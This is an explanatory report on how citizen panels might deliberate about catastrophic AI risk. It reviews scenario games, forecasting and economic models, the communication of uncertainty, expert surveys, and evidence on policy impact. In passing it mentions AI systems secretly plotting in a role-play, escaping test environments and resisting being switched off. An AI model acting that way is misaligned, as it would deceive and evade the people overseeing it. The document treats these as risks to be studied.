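*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. Because play begins after control has been lost, the exercise can't help anyone judge how likely that loss is. It could still suit a panel that has to decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

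### A story with dice

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also built a role-play exercise around it. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertises a session of the exercise in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. The game begins in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, the company's leadership and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months in the game, so a session of three to four hours covers six months to two years.

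Having someone play the AI systems makes the session lively, but that player's choices also settle the main factual dispute. If the player decides that the AI is secretly plotting, the group will experience something like Carlsmith's fourth step, and if the player makes it loyal, the group won't. The group learns nothing from either session about how real systems behave. Members can learn how hard it would be for a safety team to tell a plotting AI from a loyal one, especially if the facilitator gives the AI player's instructions to that player alone.

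Detail can also mislead. If a story contains ten details and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance. Yet listeners tend to find a story more likely as details are added, because details make it easier to picture.

AI Futures Project members compared the scenario with events in mid-2026 and judged that real progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. They also recorded a clear miss, because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's leading AI projects and made computing power a priority, as it had by then in the scenario. So the scenario did better on technology than on politics, which is a problem for a game whose players spend most of their time on politics.

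### A date that depends on the trend

The same group publishes a model on a public website where anyone can change the settings. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It extends that trend using assumptions about computing power, research staff and how much AI speeds up AI research. The main result is a date for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones run up to superintelligence. The modellers acknowledge that only some of the settings rest on data and that the rest are their own guesses.

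A forecast can depend more on the model's design than on the data. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, and the modellers say that changes to the model mattered more than new evidence. Users can also choose the shape of the trend. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replaced an accelerating trend with a steady exponential one and changed nothing else, the forecast date became five years later, 2034. New evidence can also move the forecast quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, so an assembly that met in January and again in April would have seen two different forecasts from him.

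The mid-2026 version adds two other ways to estimate the date, one from company revenue and one from how much faster programmers work with AI. A panel can do a simple form of the second on paper. It subtracts 1 from the current speed-up, assumes the result doubles every five months, and works out how long it will take for programmers to work 20 times as fast as without AI. If programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that number has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

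| Current speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Months until 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a study by METR, which tests AI systems | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

The forecasts differ by more than two and a half years because people disagree about how useful AI is to programmers now. METR thinks its figure is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may overestimate the benefit. A member who has only heard that experts disagree about the future could learn a lot from this table.

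The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates, which its members found somewhat encouraging. But the same people guessed the settings for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also disagree about how to use the output. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the methods agreed. Brendan Halstead, another modeller, thought the model overconfident and cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

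The website opens with one forecaster's settings already in place. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they changed the default from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion. That is a sensible reason, but the British energy calculator showed that starting examples can affect what people choose, so a panel should see both forecasters' settings.

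The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a panel asked whether to slow it down would see only what happens if nobody does. The mid-2026 version is much more useful for this purpose because it can estimate the effect of limits on computing power, but it doesn't estimate whether the systems would be dangerous once built.

### An economy in which nothing goes wrong

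Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI could affect the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which produce more capable AI. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change assumptions such as how much computing power it would take to automate every task. The results include investment, the share of tasks that AI performs, and the size of the economy.

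GATE can help people understand bottlenecks because it treats tasks as dependent on one another. In an invented example that uses the same kind of formula, suppose AI makes some tasks 100 times as productive and people can't switch to the others. If AI does this for half of all tasks, the combined output of labour only doubles. At 90% of tasks it rises about ninefold, and at 100% it rises a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from the last tenth of tasks, so it matters a great deal whether AI can do all of them or only nearly all.

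By default, GATE assumes that full automation is possible and that investors know this. Users can give the investors doubts, but Epoch AI explains in the documentation that the simulation still automates the largest share of tasks that the investors consider possible. If a user gives full automation a 20% chance, the investors become more cautious, but full automation still happens. Someone who missed that explanation could easily think the result had proved their doubts wrong.

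GATE also doesn't represent losing control of AI. No setting produces a catastrophe, and faster automation appears only as faster growth. This is a reasonable limit for an economic model, but a panel that used GATE alone to discuss advanced AI risk would be studying only the benefits. Epoch AI stresses that the results are not its forecasts, that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers, and that some combinations of settings give unreliable results because the program can't solve the equations properly. Members of an assembly would find it hard to tell such an error from a real result.

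Epoch AI originally offered an online "playground" where readers could change the settings. The overview in the newer documentation doesn't mention it, so an organiser should check that it still works before planning a session around it.

### Drawing the loops

A causal loop diagram could include the social reactions that these forecasting and growth models mostly leave out. The Odyssean Institute plans to draw one that shows interconnected risks, and Carlsmith's report contains most of what a panel would need to draw its own. In one loop, accidents lead to recalls, laws and agreements, which reduce later accidents. In another, companies that spend time on safety are at a competitive disadvantage, so they release systems sooner, which increases the pressure on their rivals to do the same.

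Members can tell what each loop does by counting its minus signs, which mark arrows where more of one thing means less of the next. A loop with an odd number of minus signs counteracts change, as with accidents and laws, while a loop with an even number, including zero, amplifies it, as with competition. This method takes a few minutes to teach and needs no computer.

The diagram also needs timings, because they can determine which loop dominates. Suppose the harm from AI accidents doubles every six months, and governments take 18 months to pass a law that halves it. By then the harm has grown eightfold, and the law brings it down to four times the original level. If the harm doubles every two years instead, it grows by about 68% before the law passes, and the law then brings it to 16% below the original level. The diagram has the same arrows in both cases. A group that has just drawn a loop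 labelled "accidents lead to regulation" may feel reassured by it, so the facilitator should ask how long each effect takes.

### Safeguards for a session

The faults in these tools suggest some precautions, although these are inferences from how the tools work, not results from trials with panels.

A facilitator can show side by side rival models that differ in structure. The AI Futures Model and GATE would make a poor pair. They give different results, but both make progress depend heavily on computing power and neither estimates the chance of losing control, so comparing them would not reveal what they have in common. Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe and a list of conditions for safety make a better pair, and each member of the group can assign probabilities to both. If someone's answers give a 5% chance that every step happens and a 26% chance that every safety condition holds, the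 remaining 69% covers futures that neither list describes. The facilitator can then ask the group what happens in those futures, which is a better question than whose number is right.

Participants should also be able to change the model's structure, not only its sliders. Before they see Carlsmith's steps, each table could write its own list of what would have to happen. The group could then compare the lists to see which steps came from the expert and which seemed obvious to everyone. This takes perhaps an hour.

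Members can introduce mistakes when they change a model, so a modeller needs to be in the room. Suppose a member thinks Carlsmith's list ignores governments and adds a seventh step, "no law prevents it", with a probability of 70%. This lowers the overall probability from 5.1% to 3.6%. But Carlsmith's figures for the fourth and fifth steps already allow for governments reacting to accidents, so the new step may count the same laws twice. The modeller should explain this and let the group decide whether to keep the step and raise the other figures.

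Finally, members should get a written list of what each tool omits before they use it. For the tools here, it might look like this:

| Tool | What members need to learn elsewhere | Who it has reached |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six steps | Which policies would lower the risk | Mainly researchers |
| Intelligence Rising | How likely its events are in reality | Mainly decision-makers, with a board game for education |
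| *AI 2027* exercise | What happens if progress is slow | Local groups such as the one in Montréal, which already follow AI safety |
| AI Futures Model | Whether the systems would be dangerous | Anyone with a web browser |
| GATE | What happens if people lose control | Researchers, and the public through the original playground |
| Causal loop diagram | How strong and how fast each effect is | Depends on who draws it |

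Someone other than the modeller should write the list, since people find it hard to notice their own assumptions. The organisers could also leave a few blank rows and ask for additions after the first session, when members have had a chance to notice what is missing.

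## How uncertainty is put to citizens, and what each way does

Besides listing what a model leaves out, organisers of an AI panel have to tell members how precise a figure is, how far experts disagree, and that there may be possibilities no one has thought of. Experiments, mostly on official statistics and climate reports, show that some common ways of wording such uncertainty work badly.

### Four doubts on one briefing sheet

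Suppose a panel wants to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Using the 2023 survey of AI researchers and Carlsmith's six-step calculation, the organisers could write:

| Kind of doubt | What the briefing sheet could say |
|---|---|
| A range around a number | The average answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 16%. Another sample of similar researchers would probably have given an average between 15% and 17%. |
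| Doubt about the model | One well-known calculation multiplies six probabilities and gets 5%. It leaves out people who use AI to seize power, and a different list of steps could give a very different result. |
| Disagreement among experts | The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Dr A expects developers to notice dangerous behaviour in time. Dr B expects the systems to hide it. |
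| Ignorance of what could happen | Nobody has seen people lose control of an advanced AI system. There may be dangers, or safeguards, that no one has thought of. |

The range in the first row is narrow only because the survey was large. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and twice that divided by the square root of the sample size, 1,321, gives a margin of about 1.3 points. Surveying four times as many researchers would halve the margin even if they disagreed just as much. A member who saw only that row could easily conclude that scientists had measured the risk to within a point or two.

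Each of the four doubts also needs a different response. A bigger survey narrows the range, and a rival model can expose the weaknesses of the first. Members can cross-examine experts who disagree. To guard against what nobody has thought of, they can prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. Although the range is the easiest row in the table to print, it is the least important under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree even on the right model.

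### Ranges and vague warnings

Organisers may worry that admitting doubt about one figure will make members distrust the whole sheet. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

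On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague warning. Only the warning reduced trust in the people who wrote the report. When the researchers pooled the four online experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number slightly, but the warning reduced it more than three times as much. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that a warning without numbers reduced trust more than a range did.

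On the BBC site, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain without measurably reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. In another of the experiments, which used migration figures, people who disliked immigration reacted to the uncertainty much as people who welcomed it did. That is mildly encouraging for deliberation about AI, since some members will arrive with strong views.

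People mostly noticed that a number came with a range and paid little attention to the range's width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, people judged the number about equally uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. This would be a serious failure on an AI briefing sheet, because a range of 4% to 6% should lead to a very different discussion from a range of 0% to 70%. The organisers could explain the wider range in a sentence, by saying that some researchers think the outcome is practically impossible and others think it is more likely than not.

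These experiments also used figures that statisticians can measure. A statistical office calculates its range from the size of its sample, whereas a witness who says "between 1% and 40%" is reporting a judgement. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that ranges preserve trust because their precision makes the speaker look less incompetent. If that is right, a speaker who made up a range would gain undeserved trust. Organisers should therefore keep ranges for things that somebody has counted or calculated, and explain other doubts in words.

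Verbal statements of uncertainty can be specific. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist who had done the research stated its limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and they did not rate the scientist as less expert. An AI witness could likewise say "my estimate assumes that governments do nothing", which is much more useful than "of course, this is all very uncertain".

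### What people hear in "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives probability words official definitions. "Likely" means more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them altered, to 223 volunteers at an American university. They asked the volunteers for the lowest and highest probabilities the report's writers could have meant.

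Among volunteers who didn't have the definitions, only 6% of the ranges given for these four terms fell entirely within the official ones. Among those who could open a table of definitions with one click, only 13.5% did. People misread "very unlikely" the most. Even with the table available, 52% gave it a range entirely above 10%. Part of the confusion may come from double negatives in some of the sentences, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

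*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their readings closer to the official meanings. Changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage would also help. In the British and Australian samples, definitions based on how Americans use the words matched about 40% of readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

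A pull towards 50% makes a catastrophe that experts consider improbable sound more likely than they meant. According to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people on average take "rare" to mean a 10% risk. If a briefing sheet called an AI disaster "rare" because experts put its probability at one in 1,000, members might think it a hundred times more likely.

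Experts, too, disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, including one who took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. In their work, even a 10% chance may count as high. An AI researcher who calls a disaster "likely" could also mean a chance of 50% or less, so a facilitator should ask for a number.

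Official scales don't agree either. American intelligence guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5–20% (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). A 15% risk is therefore "very unlikely" under those guidelines but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

Asking for numbers has its own problem, because the answer options and examples on a form influence people's estimates. The lowest option in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", which groups a 4% chance of extinction with no chance at all. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw example odds for rare events. An organiser who prints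 the odds of being struck by lightning beside the question may therefore lower people's estimates.

### One survey, several headlines

Grace and colleagues also ran the 2023 survey that Kauk reanalysed. Its main question produced the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2%. A few high answers can create a gap like this. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%. The two highest answers make up 73% of the total, so the mean depends mostly on the most alarmed researchers. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

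Both figures are legitimate. The median describes a typical researcher, and the mean is the right overall probability for someone who gives every researcher's estimate equal weight. But a panel's discussion would probably differ depending on which figure it saw. The second column is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested it.

| What the briefing sheet reports | What members would probably discuss |
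|---|---|
| Median: half of the researchers said 5% or less | Whether this deserves money that could go to other problems |
| Mean: the average answer was 16%, or about one in six | How to stop it, since few people would accept such odds |
| Spread: the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% | Why experts disagree, and whether any of them really knows |
| Share: 41–51% of researchers, depending on the wording, said at least 10% | Whether a warning from nearly half the field is enough to act on |

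The last row is the easiest to misread, because someone skimming it could take 41% for the chance of disaster. The same result sounds quite different when stated as 49–59% of researchers putting the risk below 10%. A chart with a dot for every ten researchers or so would show all of this at once, and the organisers would not have to choose which figure to emphasise.

Members should also see the exact wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked a separate, randomly chosen group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI, and their answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The main question, which asked about the same outcomes caused by AI in general, produced a lower median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These results are inconsistent, because every disaster caused by a loss of control of AI is also a disaster caused by AI.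 The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The wording of the question also affected the dates the researchers forecast. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect a real difference between the two, but hardly all of it.

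A sheet that reported only the extinction question would leave out that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from such machines more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists would hide that many are both. The sheet should also mention that only 15% of the people contacted took part, and that knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

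### How two expert assessments state their doubts

Organisers who want something newer than the 2023 survey could use *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, these experts rated how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by 2030. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe.

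The 21.5% figure counts a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is very far from extinction. A member who read "5%" on one page and "21.5%" on the next might miss this difference and think the danger had quadrupled since 2023. The 18 risks also overlap and are probably correlated, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them into one overall probability. Members might still try, and treating them as independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

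The experts' average of 21.5% has a range of 16.9% to 26.4%, which again describes only how precise the average is. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. If 100 of them rated this one, the standard deviation of their answers would have been about 24 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues say plainly that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, but a reader who glanced at the table could think the range meant they nearly agreed.

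The study is clearer about where experts agree on who is vulnerable and who should act. It counts a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median on a five-point scale and at least 90% were within one point of it. For most risks, experts agreed by that standard that developers of general-purpose AI have high or primary responsibility. Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which are largely factual, from disputes about who should deal with it, which depend largely on values. This distinction helps panel members see which disputes they are as qualified as the experts to settle.

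The probabilities themselves may be unreliable. The experts who volunteered for a study of AI risk were probably more worried than their colleagues, and they rated only the risks they knew about. When they assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%. But the study didn't specify those efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and a panel can't tell from the result which policy to choose.

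By contrast, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, discusses loss of control in its summary without giving a probability. The summary describes three courses for AI progress up to 2030 (slowing down, continuing at the present rate or accelerating dramatically) and calls all of them plausible. A reader can't tell whether "plausible" means 5% or 60%. The writers may well have had no good basis for numbers, but the experiments on probability words suggest that different members would interpret the word very differently.

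The strength of the Safety Report is that it explains what evidence is missing. Its chapter on loss of control has its own list of gaps, including the lack of detailed work on how a disaster would unfold and the difficulty of deciding how capable a model must be before safeguards become compulsory. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report also acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. A panel could take its numbers from the Delphi study and its account of the gaps from the Safety Report.

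But every statement on the sheet needs a date. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that current systems can't yet cause a loss of control. A panel that met a year later would also need to hear about the Hugging Face incident.

### Choosing the witnesses

Most members will remember the witnesses better than the briefing sheet, so whoever picks the witnesses also decides how uncertain the subject appears. Organisers often invite one expert from each side. On climate change this can create a false balance, because about 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing it. AI researchers have no such consensus on extinction, so pairing a worried witness with a sceptic gives a fairer picture than it would on climate, but two people still can't represent estimates that range from 0% to 70%.

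When there are only a few witnesses, picking them at random would be worse than choosing them deliberately. If 41% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, two randomly chosen witnesses would both be below 10% about 35% of the time and both at 10% or above about 17% of the time, so more than half of all panels would hear only one side. With six witnesses, the chance that none puts the risk at 10% or more falls to about 4%. Organisers who can invite only two or three would do better to choose them deliberately, then show panel members how each witness's estimate compares with those of the researchers surveyed.

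Balancing witnesses by the probabilities they give isn't enough, because two witnesses can give the same number for different reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. A famous machine-learning researcher may therefore be a poor witness on whether a model could escape, even if they are excellent on how developers train it.

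Lay people seem to notice when a critic's expertise is in a different subject from the claim, if someone points it out. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with just over 100 people in each. Participants read short news articles in which a scientist made a claim, for example about how high northern black swifts fly on moonlit nights, and another expert called it debatable. In all three experiments, people trusted the first scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the critic's expertise was in a different subject.

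Vested interests made much less difference. Students took some account of them, but the other two groups largely ignored them, even when the critic worked for a company that stood to lose money if the claim was true. This matters for an AI panel because its best-informed witnesses may work for AI companies or campaign against them. Printing a witness's employer on the programme probably isn't enough, so a facilitator could ask witnesses, in front of the members, what they themselves would gain or lose from a pause.

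Van Antwerpen and colleagues included a critic in every article, so their experiments can't show whether disagreement itself lowers trust. They also used uncontroversial claims, and citizens who already dislike technology companies might well be more alert to a vested interest.

Some witnesses may also underestimate the members. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A witness who thinks this could easily mistake a good question for a misunderstanding.

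A well-prepared chair cannot replace a second witness either. At Harvard, Kestin gathered counterarguments in advance, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Soares answered them, but the audience never heard how a committed sceptic would have replied to his answers. A panel could let the two witnesses question each other and ask each what evidence would change their mind.

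### Does admitting doubt do harm?

Osman and colleagues, quoted by van der Bles and colleagues, argue that the drive for more transparency about uncertainty in science does more harm than good. People may take uncertainty as a sign of bad science, and doctors worry that it will overwhelm their patients. Others fear that it gives people an excuse to do nothing. Budescu and colleagues complain that some of the IPCC's critics use uncertainty to dismiss its findings altogether. With AI, an opponent of regulation could point to the researchers who answered 0%, and a campaigner for a ban to those who answered 70%.

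Supporters of openness reply that hiding doubt misleads people, and that they find out when a forecast fails. For example, AI researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A panel that had been told 2060 as a fact would have had good reason to feel misled a year later. Kestin and Soares note that AI also reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected.

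An adviser's overconfidence also shows quickly. If an adviser's 90% ranges really do contain the truth 90% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in three forecasts is 27%. If they contain it only two-thirds of the time, the chance rises to 70%.

The experiments on trust mostly support being open about uncertainty. Giving a numerical range reduces trust very little, and scientists who admit specific limitations may even gain trust. Critics are partly right that vague warnings reduce trust. But lower trust is sometimes appropriate, since someone who believed the risk was exactly 5% should trust that number less after seeing how widely researchers disagree.

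The evidence on inaction is much weaker, because van der Bles and colleagues measured trust, mood and how uncertain a figure seemed, not what people were willing to do. They didn't follow readers until a forecast failed, so the argument about being found out rests mostly on common sense. A search in early December 2026 found no experiment that varied how organisers present uncertainty about AI risk. The Harvard event comes closest, and its audience left more confident on average, but everyone there heard the same presentation, so it can't show what effect a different one would have had.

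Doubt is probably less likely to lead to inaction when someone connects it to a decision. The Safety Report does this by describing an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. As with the oversight body in the earlier example, panel members can support a cheap safeguard without agreeing on how likely the harm is. But if a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth having only if the chance of that loss is above 10%. The panel then has a good reason to spend an afternoon on whether to use the median estimate of 5% or the mean of 16%.

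## Whether deliberation about AI has changed policy

Public panels on catastrophic AI risk make recommendations to governments or companies, which can usually ignore them. Organisers often use "impact" for four different results, each harder to show than the one before.

| Result | What would show it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Tests of participants and a control group | Members can explain why an AI system might resist being switched off |
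| Attention | An official reply or a citation in a policy document | A minister discusses the panel's report in parliament |
| Match | A later decision that does what the panel asked | The government makes AI companies report escapes from test environments |
| Influence | Evidence that the decision would not have happened otherwise | The minister opposed that rule until the panel supported it |

Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations and the government carries out nine of them within three years. If it would have carried out seven anyway, the panel was responsible for only two, though its organisers will probably claim all nine. Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the panel, so claims of influence always rest partly on a guess. Some guesses are much better than others, for instance when officials had opposed a measure in writing before the panel recommended it.

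### Why a match proves little

Officials tend to carry out the proposals they already like. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) measured this by following 571 proposals from 39 public participation exercises that Spanish local authorities ran between 2007 and 2011. The exercises included participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the council's money, as well as strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off workshops. Most were not mini-publics, and the proposals were for things like a business incubator or a walking trail from a castle.

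In 2014 the researchers used official records and 162 interviews to trace what happened to each proposal. The councils had fully implemented 35% of them. Of the rest, about half had been changed or only partly carried out, and about half had come to nothing. So authorities do act on some proposals, at least for small local projects, contrary to the common suspicion that they discard them all.

But the proposals did not all have the same chance. The researchers estimated how the probability of full implementation varied with several features.

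| Feature of the proposal | Chance if it has the feature | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Governing party and civil servants fully support it | 46% | 17% |
| It challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Cheap proposals also did better than expensive ones, as did proposals that somebody else would help pay for. The town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no measurable difference.

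Officials fully supported about 78% of the proposals. At the rates in the first row of the table, councils would implement about 40 of 100 typical proposals: about 36 of the 78 that officials fully supported and about four of the other 22. Officials would therefore have fully supported roughly nine in ten of the implemented proposals. The remaining four are the best candidates for cases where deliberation influenced policy.

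This calculation is rough and could understate what the residents achieved. They may have persuaded some officials during the process, and the proposals those officials came to support would count as ones that officials supported. The researchers gathered their information three to seven years later, partly from officials, who may remember supporting whatever the council eventually built. Font and colleagues think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead anyway. They also warn that the overall success rate may be too high, because the worst-run exercises left no records to study.

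An AI panel's success rate therefore reflects what it asked for more than how well it reasoned. A campaign to teach people about AI is cheap, and most governments already like the idea. A pause in developing the most capable systems would cost a great deal, contradict current policy almost everywhere and have little support in any finance ministry. A panel that recommended the campaign would probably look more influential than one that recommended the pause, even if the government had planned the campaign before the panel met.

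### Partial uptake, and the French climate convention

The available figures for mini-publics look better than the Spanish ones. A 2020 OECD report had information on what happened to the recommendations of 55 deliberative processes. Authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in about three quarters of these cases, and none in about one in ten. But the 55 cases were only about a fifth of the OECD's collection, and authorities that act on their citizens' advice have more reason to report it. The figures also count matches between recommendations and what authorities did, so they have the same problem as the Spanish study, and they lack its information on what officials wanted.

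The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, chosen by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020 to work out how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. He rejected three of the 149 proposals almost at once, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and ministries and parliament then weakened many of the others. The convention's measured effect on policy therefore depends heavily on how the weakened proposals are counted.

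In early 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the proposals unchanged. Ministers reported a much higher figure by also counting measures they had partly adopted.

A law that looks like a weakened version of a citizens' proposal may have come partly from elsewhere. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. In spring 2020, before the convention voted on its final report, the government imposed a limit of two and a half hours on Air France as a condition of its pandemic rescue. The 2021 climate law then applied the same limit to all airlines. The citizens can take some credit for that extension, but hardly any for the choice of two and a half hours.

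The convention probably influenced policy, since its report set much of the agenda for the 2021 law and ministers had to explain in public why they were departing from it. No one can say precisely how different French climate policy would have been without the convention.

### Panels that nobody in power had asked for

The People's Panel on AI, whose 11 members met at the fringe of the Bletchley summit, had no government sponsor. Governments published their joint declaration on the summit's first day, too early for the panel's recommendations to affect it. Connected by Data's *Connected Conversation People's Panel* (2024) presents the organisers' modest view that deliberation around a big event may not make the public decision-makers, but can give policymakers the public's "voices and perspectives". The organisers add that it costs only a small share of the event's budget. On the scale above,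 they are claiming attention, which is believable for a panel that met near the people it wanted to reach.

Some influence may come through people rather than recommendations. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, now chairs a panel that advises the British government on using AI responsibly in public services, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. Someone who has watched citizens deliberate about AI may well give different advice. But Tennison had previously led the Open Data Institute and would have been an obvious candidate even without the People's Panel. The advisory panel also has limited powers. It states in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that it is not a governance body and can't represent all the communities that AI in public services affects. It invites people to write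 in about their experiences, but can't promise to reply.

Timing was also a problem for the Belgian panel, even though a government had commissioned it. Its members wanted the EU's AI Act to put deepfakes in a higher risk category, but EU negotiators had agreed on the Act's main content in December 2023, before the panel first met. The panel could not realistically have changed the categories, though it could still have affected how officials applied the Act or what they proposed next.

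The Swiss assembly, organised by a research centre, had a different purpose. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* connects the project with the centre's mission of supporting informed citizens and evidence-based public debate. Learning and attention would count as success by that standard, and it would be an added benefit if a canton later adopted the members' label for things made by humans.

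### A well-timed poll in Colorado

The Stanford deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law took place in October 2025, about seven months before the state replaced the law. The timing alone does not show that the poll influenced the legislature.

The earlier history makes this unlikely. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed the original law in 2024 and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only postponed the law until June 2026. A working group that included lawmakers and the offices of the governor and the attorney general then tried to resolve the disagreement. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill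 to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for it.

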